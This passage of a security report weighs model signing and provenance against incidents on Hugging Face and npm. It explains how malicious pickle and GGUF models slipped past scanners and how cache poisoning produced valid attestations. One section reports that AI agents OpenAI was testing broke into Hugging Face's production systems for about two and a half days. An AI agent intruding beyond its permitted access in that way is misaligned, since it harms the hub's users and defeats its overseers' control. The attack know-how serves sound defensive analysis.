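Press reports give much larger counts of bad models. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The four million may be scans rather than models, because *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports that the same database held four million scans of 1.4 million repositories in April 2025. Protect AI flagged 1.3 per cent of models if it examined four million, or 3.7 per cent if it examined 1.4 million.

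Most scanner flags do not indicate attacks. A scanner may flag a harmless model because its file format could carry code. JFrog flagged about 100 models in early 2024 and judged ten of them "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article that l33tdawg (2024) reposted. Most of the others appeared to be demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

Scanners also miss real attacks. Hugging Face checks every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV, runs Picklescan on pickle files, and adds results from Protect AI and JFrog. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that got through. ClamAV and Protect AI found nothing wrong, and Picklescan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. ReversingLabs, which discovered the models, explains that Picklescan looks for a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can use one that isn't on the list. Picklescan also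 handled broken pickle files badly. Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order, so malicious code at the start can run before Python reaches the broken part.

Model hubs don't always block downloads of models they flag as unsafe. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that ran commands and contacted outside servers when loaded. Hugging Face had marked it unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

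Safer formats address the problem by excluding code. Six of the thirteen loading options that Digregorio and colleagues compared can run arbitrary code by design. PyTorch's restricted mode, the default from version 2.6, accepts only weights and simple data from a pickle file. According to ThreatRoundup, this mode would have blocked the pickles in the AI agent's first model.

Digregorio and colleagues also found six previously unknown flaws in features that were advertised as safe but still loaded whole models, each of which let an attacker run code. Some were in Keras, whose "safe mode" is supposed to prevent this. Storing a model as plain data doesn't prevent such attacks if the data can determine which code the loader runs. The researchers' survey of practitioners suggests that names like "safe mode" make people trust these features more than they should.

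### What would have stopped these uploads

Nobody tested the possible defences on these cases, so the entries below are inferences from how each attack worked. An allowlist here means a company's own list of reviewed and approved models.

| Upload | Any valid signature | Required publisher identity | Allowlist | Scanner | Safer format or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | No | Yes, if OpenAI signs its releases | Yes | Possibly | No, because users ran a script |
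| GGUF models with a hidden program | No | No | Yes, if the reviewer finds the hidden program | A specialised one | In part |
| GGUF models that target agents | No | No | Yes, if the reviewer reads the template | A specialised one | No |
| AI agent's fake Llama model | No | Only for users who insist on Meta's own release | Yes | Possibly | Yes, with custom code switched off |
| AI agent's model without weights | No | Only for users who insist on the original developer | Yes | It drew no warning | Yes, with custom code switched off |
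| Models with broken pickle files | No | No | Yes | Several missed them | Yes |

Requiring a valid signature from any account would not have stopped the attackers for long, because they could have signed from their own accounts. At most, the transparency log would have recorded accounts that they never meant to use again.

Requiring a signature from a particular identity works much better when an attacker impersonates a known company. It helps less with fine-tuned and quantized models, because users expect those to come from publishers they don't know. The people who published the GGUF models with hidden malware weren't pretending to be a laboratory, and users who chose their models would have accepted their signatures.

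An allowlist does best in the table, but its effectiveness depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who approved one of the GGUF models before 26 November might have seen an ordinary template and missed the program hidden in the file. Pinning the approved version would have kept out the new template, but not the hidden program. Safetensors, a format that stores only weights, would have helped with the hidden program because it rejects files with unexplained extra bytes, but models in that format still come with a template in a separate file.

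An allowlist also doesn't need signatures to work against impostors. An engineer who always downloads from the account named openai would have avoided the fake Privacy Filter. Signing adds protection if somebody takes over that account or breaks into the hub and changes a genuine model. None of the uploads described here was an attack of that kind. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder in its July 2026 break-in had modified public models, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

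### Flagged models and their descendants

Once someone has identified a bad model, users need to know which other models and programs depend on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* tracked 16,977 models from Protect AI's database. Developers had referred to 3,757 of them (22.1 per cent) in public code on GitHub, in more than 21,000 places across over 5,000 repositories. The researchers also found 419 fine-tuned descendants, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that used the flagged models.

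The scanner flagged one sentiment classifier because its pickle file could run code, which doesn't mean that anyone had put malicious code there. The classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories, five of which shipped it inside container images meant for production. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, some of which kept the pickle format. If an attacker took over the classifier's repository, all of these users would be exposed the next time they downloaded the model.

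The count of 419 descendants is probably too low. The researchers found them through the "base model" tag, which publishers fill in themselves, so they would have missed any descendant whose publisher left the tag out. They also searched GitHub for exact model names, which would miss any program that reads the name from a private settings file. There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how many derived models on Hugging Face name their parent correctly.

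A tag or a title is also easy to fake. One of the six repositories that HiddenLayer linked to the Privacy Filter attack was called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF. The name implies a Qwen model that was trained on answers from Anthropic's Claude and then converted to GGUF. A user could not have confirmed any of this from the name, and the repository included a script meant to install malware.

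## Incident reports: compromised publishers and compromised hosts

The people who uploaded those malicious models used their own accounts, so users could have avoided them by insisting on a publisher they knew. Attackers who take over a real publisher's account or build system are harder to avoid, because they can release malware under a name people already trust. Hardly any models are signed, so model hubs provide little evidence of how well signatures protect against such attackers. Software packages provide more evidence. In 2026, attackers took over several projects whose packages came with signed build records.

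### What packages can and cannot tell us about models

npm's build records depend on Sigstore, as most OMS signatures are meant to. Under trusted publishing, according to Datadog Security Labs, a maintainer registers a particular GitHub repository and workflow in a package's settings, and npm then lets that workflow publish with a short-lived credential. The workflow signs the attestation under the same identity. An automated job that signs models would rely on the same parts, and attackers have already spent years looking for weak points in them.

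AI systems also depend on software packages, and the attacks of 2026 reached Mistral AI's Python package, a safety library from Guardrails AI, and a program that connects AI models to outside tools. Even if a company checks every byte of a model, attackers can still steal its passwords through a compromised library installed alongside it.

Attacks on packages differ from attacks on model files in two ways. The first is speed. npm can run a package's code as soon as somebody installs it, and many projects pick up new versions automatically, so malware can spread within minutes. A model stored as plain weights can't run code when it is installed, and the insurer's engineer may choose a new model only once a month. The second is detection. People usually discover a malicious package within hours because they can read its code, while a backdoor in a model's weights could go unnoticed for much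 longer. Package attacks are therefore good evidence of how attackers obtain valid signatures, but poor evidence of how long a signed backdoor would go unnoticed in a model.

### TanStack

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages, according to GitHub's *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026). Installing any of these versions ran a program that collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and private keys.

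TanStack had a test workflow that ran code proposed by outsiders. The attacker used it to leave altered files in a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. When the release workflow loaded those files, they took its identity token and published the malware. The attacker didn't steal an npm token or edit the release workflow. The malware's attestations named TanStack's real repository, main branch and release workflow, and SLSA describes them as indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

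The malware also searched for other packages that each victim maintained, then published infected versions of them. The Hacker News reports that the campaign reached packages from Mistral AI, Guardrails AI, UiPath and OpenSearch, and cites a count of more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI. Mistral AI said its investigation pointed to an affected developer's device. The malware could also spread with ordinary npm tokens that it found on victims' machines, so not every infected package was a failure of provenance.

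Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity called this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations, and described the attestations as SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project disputed the level, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which lacks Level 3's isolation requirements, and that a platform meeting those requirements would have blocked the poisoned cache.

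The SLSA project has a reputation to defend, but it is right about the mechanism. Its Level 3 rules explicitly ban cache poisoning, and the attack in this form depended on cache poisoning. It is less certain that Level 3 would have stopped the attacker altogether. A badly configured test workflow, which SLSA accepts is outside its scope, already let him run code with the repository's privileges, and he might have found another way to use those privileges.

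The reply also offers little help to someone deciding whether to install a TanStack package that evening. SLSA concedes that a check for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have passed. A user who insisted on Level 3 would have rejected the malware, but also every legitimate release from the same build service. Most users would probably have mistaken the attestations for Level 3, since a specialist security company did. To move to Level 3, a GitHub project has to build through a shared workflow that its developers don't write. Fewer people can then tamper with the build, but everyone has to trust whoever controls the workflow.

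A much simpler alert, for packages published by failed runs, might have helped. Both runs that published the malware failed because a test step detected a problem after the packages were out. SLSA estimates that such an alert would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026).

The volunteer in the running example could suffer the same attack if he converts models in a GitHub workflow that reuses a cached copy of the conversion program. An attacker who alters that copy could plant a backdoor in every file the workflow produces, and each file would still have a genuine signature from the right workflow. Level 3 isolation would prevent this attack. So would an independent rebuild on another machine, if the conversion has only one correct output.

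### Honest builds of dishonest source

On 4 August an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains the data-storage library keyv. The attacker added malicious code to the source and let GitHub Actions build the release, so version 6.0.0 reached npm with a valid attestation, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026). Level 3 would have made no difference, because the source was malicious.

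Estimates of the spread vary widely. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* counts more than 400 packages, while Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* found trackers reporting from about 400 to over 2,200 packages and artefacts. According to Harness, only some of these had valid provenance, and Elastic describes the worm spreading with stolen npm credentials. As with TanStack, the largest headline number is mostly not a count of packages with valid provenance.

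Brad LaPorte, marketing chief at the security company Morphisec, argued in SC Media that companies had adopted a control that verifies custody and started treating it as proof of intent. His company sells other defences, but the criticism is fair. White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* describes another case like keyv, in which an attacker got code into the AsyncAPI project's repository in July and the project's own pipeline signed and published it.

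The GHAPPIER attack of 9 September followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. It targeted dforge-mcp, a package that gives AI models access to tools. According to the security company CloudSEK, whose findings Infosecurity Magazine reports, the attacker could already push changes to the project's main branch. He edited the release workflow so that any push would start it, and 14 minutes later rewrote it to publish without anyone's approval. His first release was broken. The second stayed the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. It contained GHAPPIER, which opened a remote shell on the victim's machine when the program started. CloudSEK found no evidence that he had exploited a flaw in GitHub or npm, or that he had compromised any organisation.

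A record of how the source changed might show whether it was free of malicious code, which build provenance cannot. SLSA's newer Source Track covers whether a change went through review and who was involved. A user could refuse any release whose source only its author had approved. That would have stopped the keyv and GHAPPIER attackers if they controlled only one account and could not switch off the review rule. Many small projects, though, have only one maintainer and so nobody else to review changes.

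A laboratory has enough people to require a second engineer to approve changes to training code. It needs this rule because an intruder with one engineer's account could otherwise add a poisoned dataset to the training script, and the laboratory's own pipeline would train on it and sign the resulting model.

### When a trusted name changes hands

In June 2026, researchers at Bloom Security reported a flaw that let an outsider publish somebody else's npm package without stealing anything. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* explains that npm identified a trusted repository by its name and didn't check the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could create a new one under the old name and publish through it.

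Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own packages and counted more than 1,500 other exposed packages. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. An unused configuration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether this also covers configurations used before the change.

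A package published this way would come with a valid attestation for the attacker's repository. A user who knew where the project had moved could notice the mismatch, but one whose policy still listed the old name would see the name they expected.

Model signing has the same weakness wherever users identify a signer by a name or email address. If a small company that fine-tunes models closes and lets its web domain lapse, whoever buys the domain could recreate the company's email address, log in with it and sign new models as the company. Customers could guard against this by pinning the digests of releases they have already tested.

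### Attacks that provenance could expose

The attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript library, is the best example of one that provenance checks could have stopped. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions directly from a maintainer's stolen npm account. Datadog Security Labs reported that the legitimate version 1.14.0 had come through trusted publishing, and VentureBeat reported that the malicious versions had no provenance. A rule against installing unattested versions of a previously attested package would therefore have rejected the malicious version 1.14.1. npm had no such rule, and it still accepted the project's old long-lived token, so the attacker could bypass trusted publishing.

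An automatic provenance check is valuable here because it runs before installation and doesn't depend on anyone having recognised the malware. One scanning company flagged the malware in six minutes, but the first infection came after 89 seconds, and npm took about three hours to remove the packages.

Sources disagree on whether axios had adopted trusted publishing before the attack. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, wrote on the day of the attack that the project still had an open request to adopt it, and Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* dates the change to after the attack. Datadog's account is more specific because it refers to a particular release, and the project may have used both publishing methods for a time. Willison also noticed that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub, a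 warning sign that does not depend on attestations.

In a June attack on Red Hat, the attestations were valid but were for builds from the wrong branches. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how an attacker with a maintainer's account put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived side branches and published more than 30 packages from them. npm accepted the packages, and the protection on the main branch did not apply. A user who accepted only builds from the main branch could have rejected them.

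The table compares two policies a user might enforce. The entries are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody tested the policies during the attacks.

| Attack | Accept any valid attestation | Accept only the expected repository, branch and workflow | What else could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios | Rejects the malware | Rejects the malware | Cancelling the old npm token |
| Red Hat | Lets it in | Rejects the malware | Allowing releases from one branch only |
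| Reuse of an abandoned repository name | Lets it in | Rejects it if the user knows the current name | Checking the permanent number |
| TanStack | Lets it in | Lets it in | Level 3 isolation, or an alert for failed runs |
| keyv | Lets it in | Lets it in | A second person's review of the source |
| GHAPPIER | Lets it in | Lets it in | A second person's review, or an alert for workflow changes |

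The stricter policy does better, but it requires the user to know how each project normally makes its releases. A company that uses five models can manage that. But a web application may depend on hundreds of packages, so a registry would have to enforce such a policy for most people to benefit.

### What the records gave investigators

After an attack, public records help people work out which releases are bad. The GHAPPIER attestation is still in Sigstore's log and identifies the attacker's commit, even though the malicious version was the latest for less than an hour. An attacker who controls a project's repository can rewrite its history but can't remove the log entry.

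In the keyv case, Cycode used public commit and registry records to establish that the attacker changed the source at 09:02 UTC and published the infected package at 09:35. For TanStack, GitHub's advisory listed the exact workflow runs and a six-minute publishing window. It advised anyone who had installed an affected version that day to treat the machine as compromised. Without those times, far more people would have had to replace their passwords and keys.

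Cycode built its timeline from ordinary commit and registry records, so the Sigstore log was not the only useful source. The log also did not show how the attackers got in. CloudSEK suspected a developer's infected machine in the GHAPPIER case but could not confirm it, and how the attackers got into Wray's account also remains unconfirmed.

The incidents are also weak evidence that the log speeds up discovery, since the log helps only publishers who watch it. If TanStack had been watching for entries under its own identity, 84 releases in six minutes would have been hard to miss. The maintainer of a project like dforge-mcp would have had to read one alert and act on it within about half an hour. A laboratory that publishes a model every few months is in a better position, since any unexpected entry is suspicious and a dedicated security team can watch for it.

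### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's breach in July 2026 tested a different argument for signing, that users should not have to trust the hub. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems and stayed there for about two and a half days. A user who downloaded a model on 12 July would reasonably want to know whether it was still the one the publisher had uploaded.

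Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It was more definite about the company's own container images and software packages, which it described as "verified clean". A later report, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), said the intruder had accessed five customer datasets and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

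These findings are reassuring but limited. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached some of Hugging Face's source-code repositories and obtained write permissions. The company found no unauthorised change that had shipped. Dubach warns against merging these statements, because gaining access to a system, changing something in it and publishing the change are separate events. Investigators can usually report only what they found. After TanStack malware reached Grafana Labs, the outside firm Mandiant likewise reported "no evidence of code tampering" in the repositories behind its products.

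Publisher signatures would have let users verify the files themselves. Suppose the laboratory had signed its model in June and the insurer downloaded it on 12 July. The insurer's engineer could check the files in minutes using the identity listed on the laboratory's website, without waiting for an investigation or relying on the breached company. This would work whatever the intruder had done to the hub.

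If a model is unsigned, a user could still check it by comparing it with a copy from before the breach or by asking the laboratory for its digests. The laboratory could also compare the hosted files with its originals and announce the result. A signature lets every user check the model without asking anyone, but it does not help keep a private dataset secret.

Nobody has reported an altered model from this breach, so it is not an example of harm that signing would have prevented. It does show that an intruder can gain deep access to the dominant hub, which advocates of signing previously had to assume was possible. But publishers sign so few models that almost none of the hub's users could have used signatures to detect tampering.

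### The attacks that leave no report

Counting incidents gives a distorted picture of how well signing works. Suppose 100 attackers want to put malware in popular packages. Eighty plan to publish it with a stolen password, and 20 plan to take over a project's build pipeline. If users reject packages without the right provenance, the first 80 fail. If those 80 give up quietly, the press reports only the other 20 attacks, all with valid attestations. Provenance stopped 80 per cent of the attacks in this example, but someone reading the press reports could easily conclude that it is useless.

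The same 20 reports would appear if the other 80 attackers had never existed, so the reports alone can't show how much the control prevented. Some of the 80 might learn to attack pipelines instead. A rise in pipeline attacks could then mean that password theft had become less useful, or only that more projects had moved to pipelines. The axios attack suggests that attackers still take an easier route when one is available.

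Comparing attacked projects with npm packages in general would help a little. Commit, a company that scores packages, found that about half of npm's top packages did not use trusted publishing. If attackers chose among those packages regardless of their defences, roughly half of the successful attacks should involve projects that used it. A much lower share would suggest that trusted publishing deters or blocks some attackers. Testing this would require a list of attacks compiled without looking at provenance. The cases here are unsuitable because they were chosen for what they reveal about provenance, and security companies gave TanStack extra attention because its malware had valid attestations.

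Registries could provide better evidence by publishing how many releases they reject for missing or mismatched provenance, and how many of those turn out to be malicious. For models, even these counts would reveal little today. If an intruder altered a randomly chosen model on Hugging Face, the model would almost certainly have no signature to check, so we would expect a lack of reports about caught tampering whether or not signature checks work.

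## Expert judgement, official guidance and interviews

Incident reports can't show how many attacks signing prevents, so companies deciding whether to adopt it rely heavily on expert advice. Many of those experts build signing tools, so interviews about how companies use signatures in practice help to balance their advice.

### The tool-builders' case

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, make the fullest argument for signing models. Their position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, starts from attacks that have happened or could easily happen. In 2023, for example, a researcher reported 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which attackers could have used to upload malicious models under other people's names.

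They think technical measures can't reliably prevent such attacks, because many depend on deceiving people or finding stolen credentials. They aim to detect attacks instead, with Certificate Transparency as their precedent. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Certificate Transparency's public logs now record certificates so that a site's owner can spot one issued without permission. A log of model signatures would let publishers spot unauthorised signatures in the same way, and would let users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else.

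Meiklejohn and colleagues present signing as a defence against two threats: someone uploading a modified model, and a hub tampering with one. Signing would not have helped in another of their examples, in which ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. They also suggest that hubs could confirm publishers' identities, which would make signing almost effortless. But under that arrangement, someone who stole a publisher's hub login could probably also sign as that publisher.

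The paper considers three objections to signing: that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are too immature, and that signing adds too much overhead. Its reply on overhead is strong. On a large server, hashing the 30-gigabyte Llama 3.1 8B took about one second, and hashing the 2.3-terabyte Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes. Signing added about half a second, and checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds. To address the tools' immaturity, the researchers propose that model hubs adopt signing first, so that nobody has to rebuild the training frameworks. Their reply on urgency is weaker because they show that attacks on models occur but don't compare the harm with that from prompt injection or other attacks.

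For training data they propose a separate commitment, which improves on the sorted Merkle tree. Proving that a page is absent from a sorted tree reveals neighbouring digests, and an outsider can test guesses against those. In their version, the laboratory uses a secret key to choose each record's place in the tree:

position of D = H(VRF(key, D)), entry = H(D, r).

Here D is the record, H is a hash function and r is a random number that hides the record. A verifiable random function (VRF) gives an unpredictable output and a proof that the laboratory calculated it correctly. If somebody asks about a page, the laboratory proves where the page would be in the tree and whether anything is there. Building a tree with 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

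Meiklejohn and colleagues give copyright as their example, but an investigator could use the same method to check whether a page now known to be poisoned was used to train a model. They rely on separate proofs of training or trusted hardware to show that the laboratory built the tree from the data it actually used. They also warn that careless use of these tools could become a box-ticking exercise that gives "a false sense of transparency".

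CoSAI's more ambitious plan has three levels of maturity. A company first signs each model's files, then links the signatures on derived models to those on their parents, and finally attaches detailed records that its deployment rules can check automatically. The paper's one case study, on NVIDIA's catalogue, reports "immediate security benefits" but gives no figures.

CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". It cites no legal authority, and the claim seems wrong. Although a signature can show that somebody else altered a model after release, it can also prove that the producer released the faulty version itself.

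### Government guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to choose reliable data sources, track provenance, check hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate changes to datasets. They recommend other controls for malicious data that gets in anyway, such as looking for anomalies and cleaning the data before training.

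NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives provenance a limited role. It recommends that publishers of web-scale datasets post hashes and that users check them, the same defence Carlini and colleagues proposed against attackers who change web pages after a dataset has indexed them. For most other attacks, it discusses defences that change the model or the system around it. For example, developers can train the model on adversarial inputs to counter evasion, or filter the model's inputs and limit its permitted actions to counter indirect prompt injection.

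| Source | Threats left to signing or provenance | Threats left to other controls | Evidence for signing or provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Modified uploads, tampering by hubs, undisclosed training data | False data commitments | Reasoning from design, with tests of speed |
| CoSAI | Tampering after signing, false claims of origin | Poor robustness, bias | Reasoning from design and one company's account |
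| *AI Data Security* | Altered datasets, unreliable sources | Poison that is already in the data | Reasoning from known attacks |
| NIST's taxonomy | Swapped web data | Evasion, most backdoors, indirect prompt injection | Experiments on attacks |

None of the four sources measures how much signing or provenance tracking reduces successful attacks on working systems. All four use cryptographic checks to detect changes to data or models, but none presents those checks as a complete defence.

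### Why signatures go unmade and unchecked

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 security practitioners from 13 organisations, typically for 50 minutes. One of the researchers was on the organising committee of KubeCon, a cloud software conference. The team recruited from that committee first, then through recommendations and industry contacts. The practitioners interviewed probably know more about signing, and think better of it, than most engineers.

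All 18 interviewees said that their teams sign finished products, but far fewer reported checking signatures. Four described rigorous checks on source code before a build, and two, both from one organisation, checked the build's signature before deployment. Only three reported checking signatures on other people's software. One engineer said of his team's signed code changes, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

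The most common obstacle to signing was managing keys, which ten people mentioned. Six had trouble making signing work with their other tools, and five pointed to a lack of expertise. Two said that managers gave engineers no incentive to sign.

Many teams did not check signatures because they relied on code review and scanning. Several people said that a stranger's signature gave them little reason to trust the stranger, and some treated signing as a formality. Customers also showed little interest in checking. One supplier signed hundreds of container images a day but knew of no customer who verified the signatures.

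Ten interviewees considered signing strong enough on its own to guarantee provenance. Seven saw it as a supplement to other records, and four as mainly a way to satisfy requirements (a few gave more than one view). Kalu and colleagues point out that the interviewees' organisations offer their customers more proof of origin than they demand from their own suppliers. If companies treat models the same way, persuading more laboratories to sign their models will protect few users.

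Interviewees described 18 security failures, four of them deliberate attacks. Only one failure, an unexploited flaw, led a team to change how it signed. That fits the registry data, in which signing rates barely changed after news of attacks.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on Sigstore. Its 17 participants match 17 of the original 18 in role and years of experience, so the two papers almost certainly draw on the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence. A follow-up survey might have provided independent evidence, but five months of requests produced only seven usable replies.

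Thirteen of the 17 participants worked at organisations that used Sigstore, and eight participants praised how easy it was to use. Six complained about the transparency log, mainly because it is public or hard to use on isolated networks. Six mentioned limits on the number of signatures or slow responses. The public log could also deter a company that fine-tunes models privately, since log entries might reveal what it is working on. The company could run its own copy of Sigstore, but only two participants had managed that, and several found the instructions inadequate. Signing with a long-lived key would also keep the work private, but the company could then no longer use the log to detect misuse.

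Better tools could help with checking more than further advice would. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. The add-on, which Red Hat includes in one of its products, adds a signature check before an application starts. It covers only applications that somebody has labelled for checking, so a company still has to decide not to accept unsigned models.

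### What practitioners thought in 2024

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a September 2024 meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies. One participant called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model came from its claimed author and that nobody had altered it. The group also wanted to know which of a model's files a hash should cover.

OMS has since provided a method for both, so the summit is no longer evidence that the tools are missing. Participants' other concerns remain more relevant. They noted that suppliers usually assess their own SLSA level and could make it up. Their companies required software inventories from suppliers mainly to comply with government rules, and had no clear way to use them. Companies could easily end up treating dataset records the same way.

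Someone at the meeting also raised cache poisoning on GitHub Actions. An attacker used that technique 20 months later to publish TanStack packages with valid attestations, which suggests that experts can identify a weakness well before projects fix it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. They must also keep technical documentation that covers the type and provenance of the data, although most open-source models are exempt from this requirement. Providers of the most capable models must protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but the Act lets providers choose how. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners.

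These are duties to disclose, and neither law requires developers to sign model files or publish hashes of their data. A summary can show a customer that a model was trained on a public web archive, but it won't help an investigator establish whether the developer's copy contained a particular poisoned page. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant because they cover the origin of data and call for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. However, those rules don't require signing either, and they did not yet apply in December 2026.

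The interviews suggest that broad rules have a limited effect. Nine of the 18 practitioners said that regulations and standards had influenced their security work, mainly by encouraging software inventories, but only two connected this influence with signing. Maven Central's much narrower signing requirement worked far better.

### How much the agreement is worth

The same people wrote several of these recommendations. Mihai Maruseac of Google co-wrote the position paper, edited CoSAI's paper, and helped to write both the introduction to OMS and the announcement of the signing library. Google launched that library in partnership with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Coalition Announces 'Model-Signing' with Sigstore*, and employees of both companies contributed to CoSAI's paper. The academic studies also share a researcher, Kalu, who worked on both interview papers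 and on the count of signatures in four registries. A contributor to a popular signing tool co-wrote the industry interview study. That person took no part in the interviews or the analysis, but helped to frame the paper and review its results.

Suppose one informed endorsement doubles the odds that signing substantially reduces risk. Four independent endorsements would multiply the odds by 16, but four documents based on the same analysis would do little more than double them. The effect of the endorsements here is between the two, probably closer to doubling.

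None of this makes these sources wrong. Admissions that go against a source's commercial interest deserve particular weight, such as when tool-builders write that a signature doesn't show how a model behaves, or a supplier says that no customer checks its signatures.

Kalu and colleagues cite an earlier count in which roughly a quarter of publicly reported attacks from 2010 to 2021 exploited missing or faulty signing. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how much risk signing removes, but it covers ordinary software and leaves out unreported attacks. Even if the same share held for models, proper signing might prevent far fewer than a quarter of attacks, because some attackers would have found another way in.
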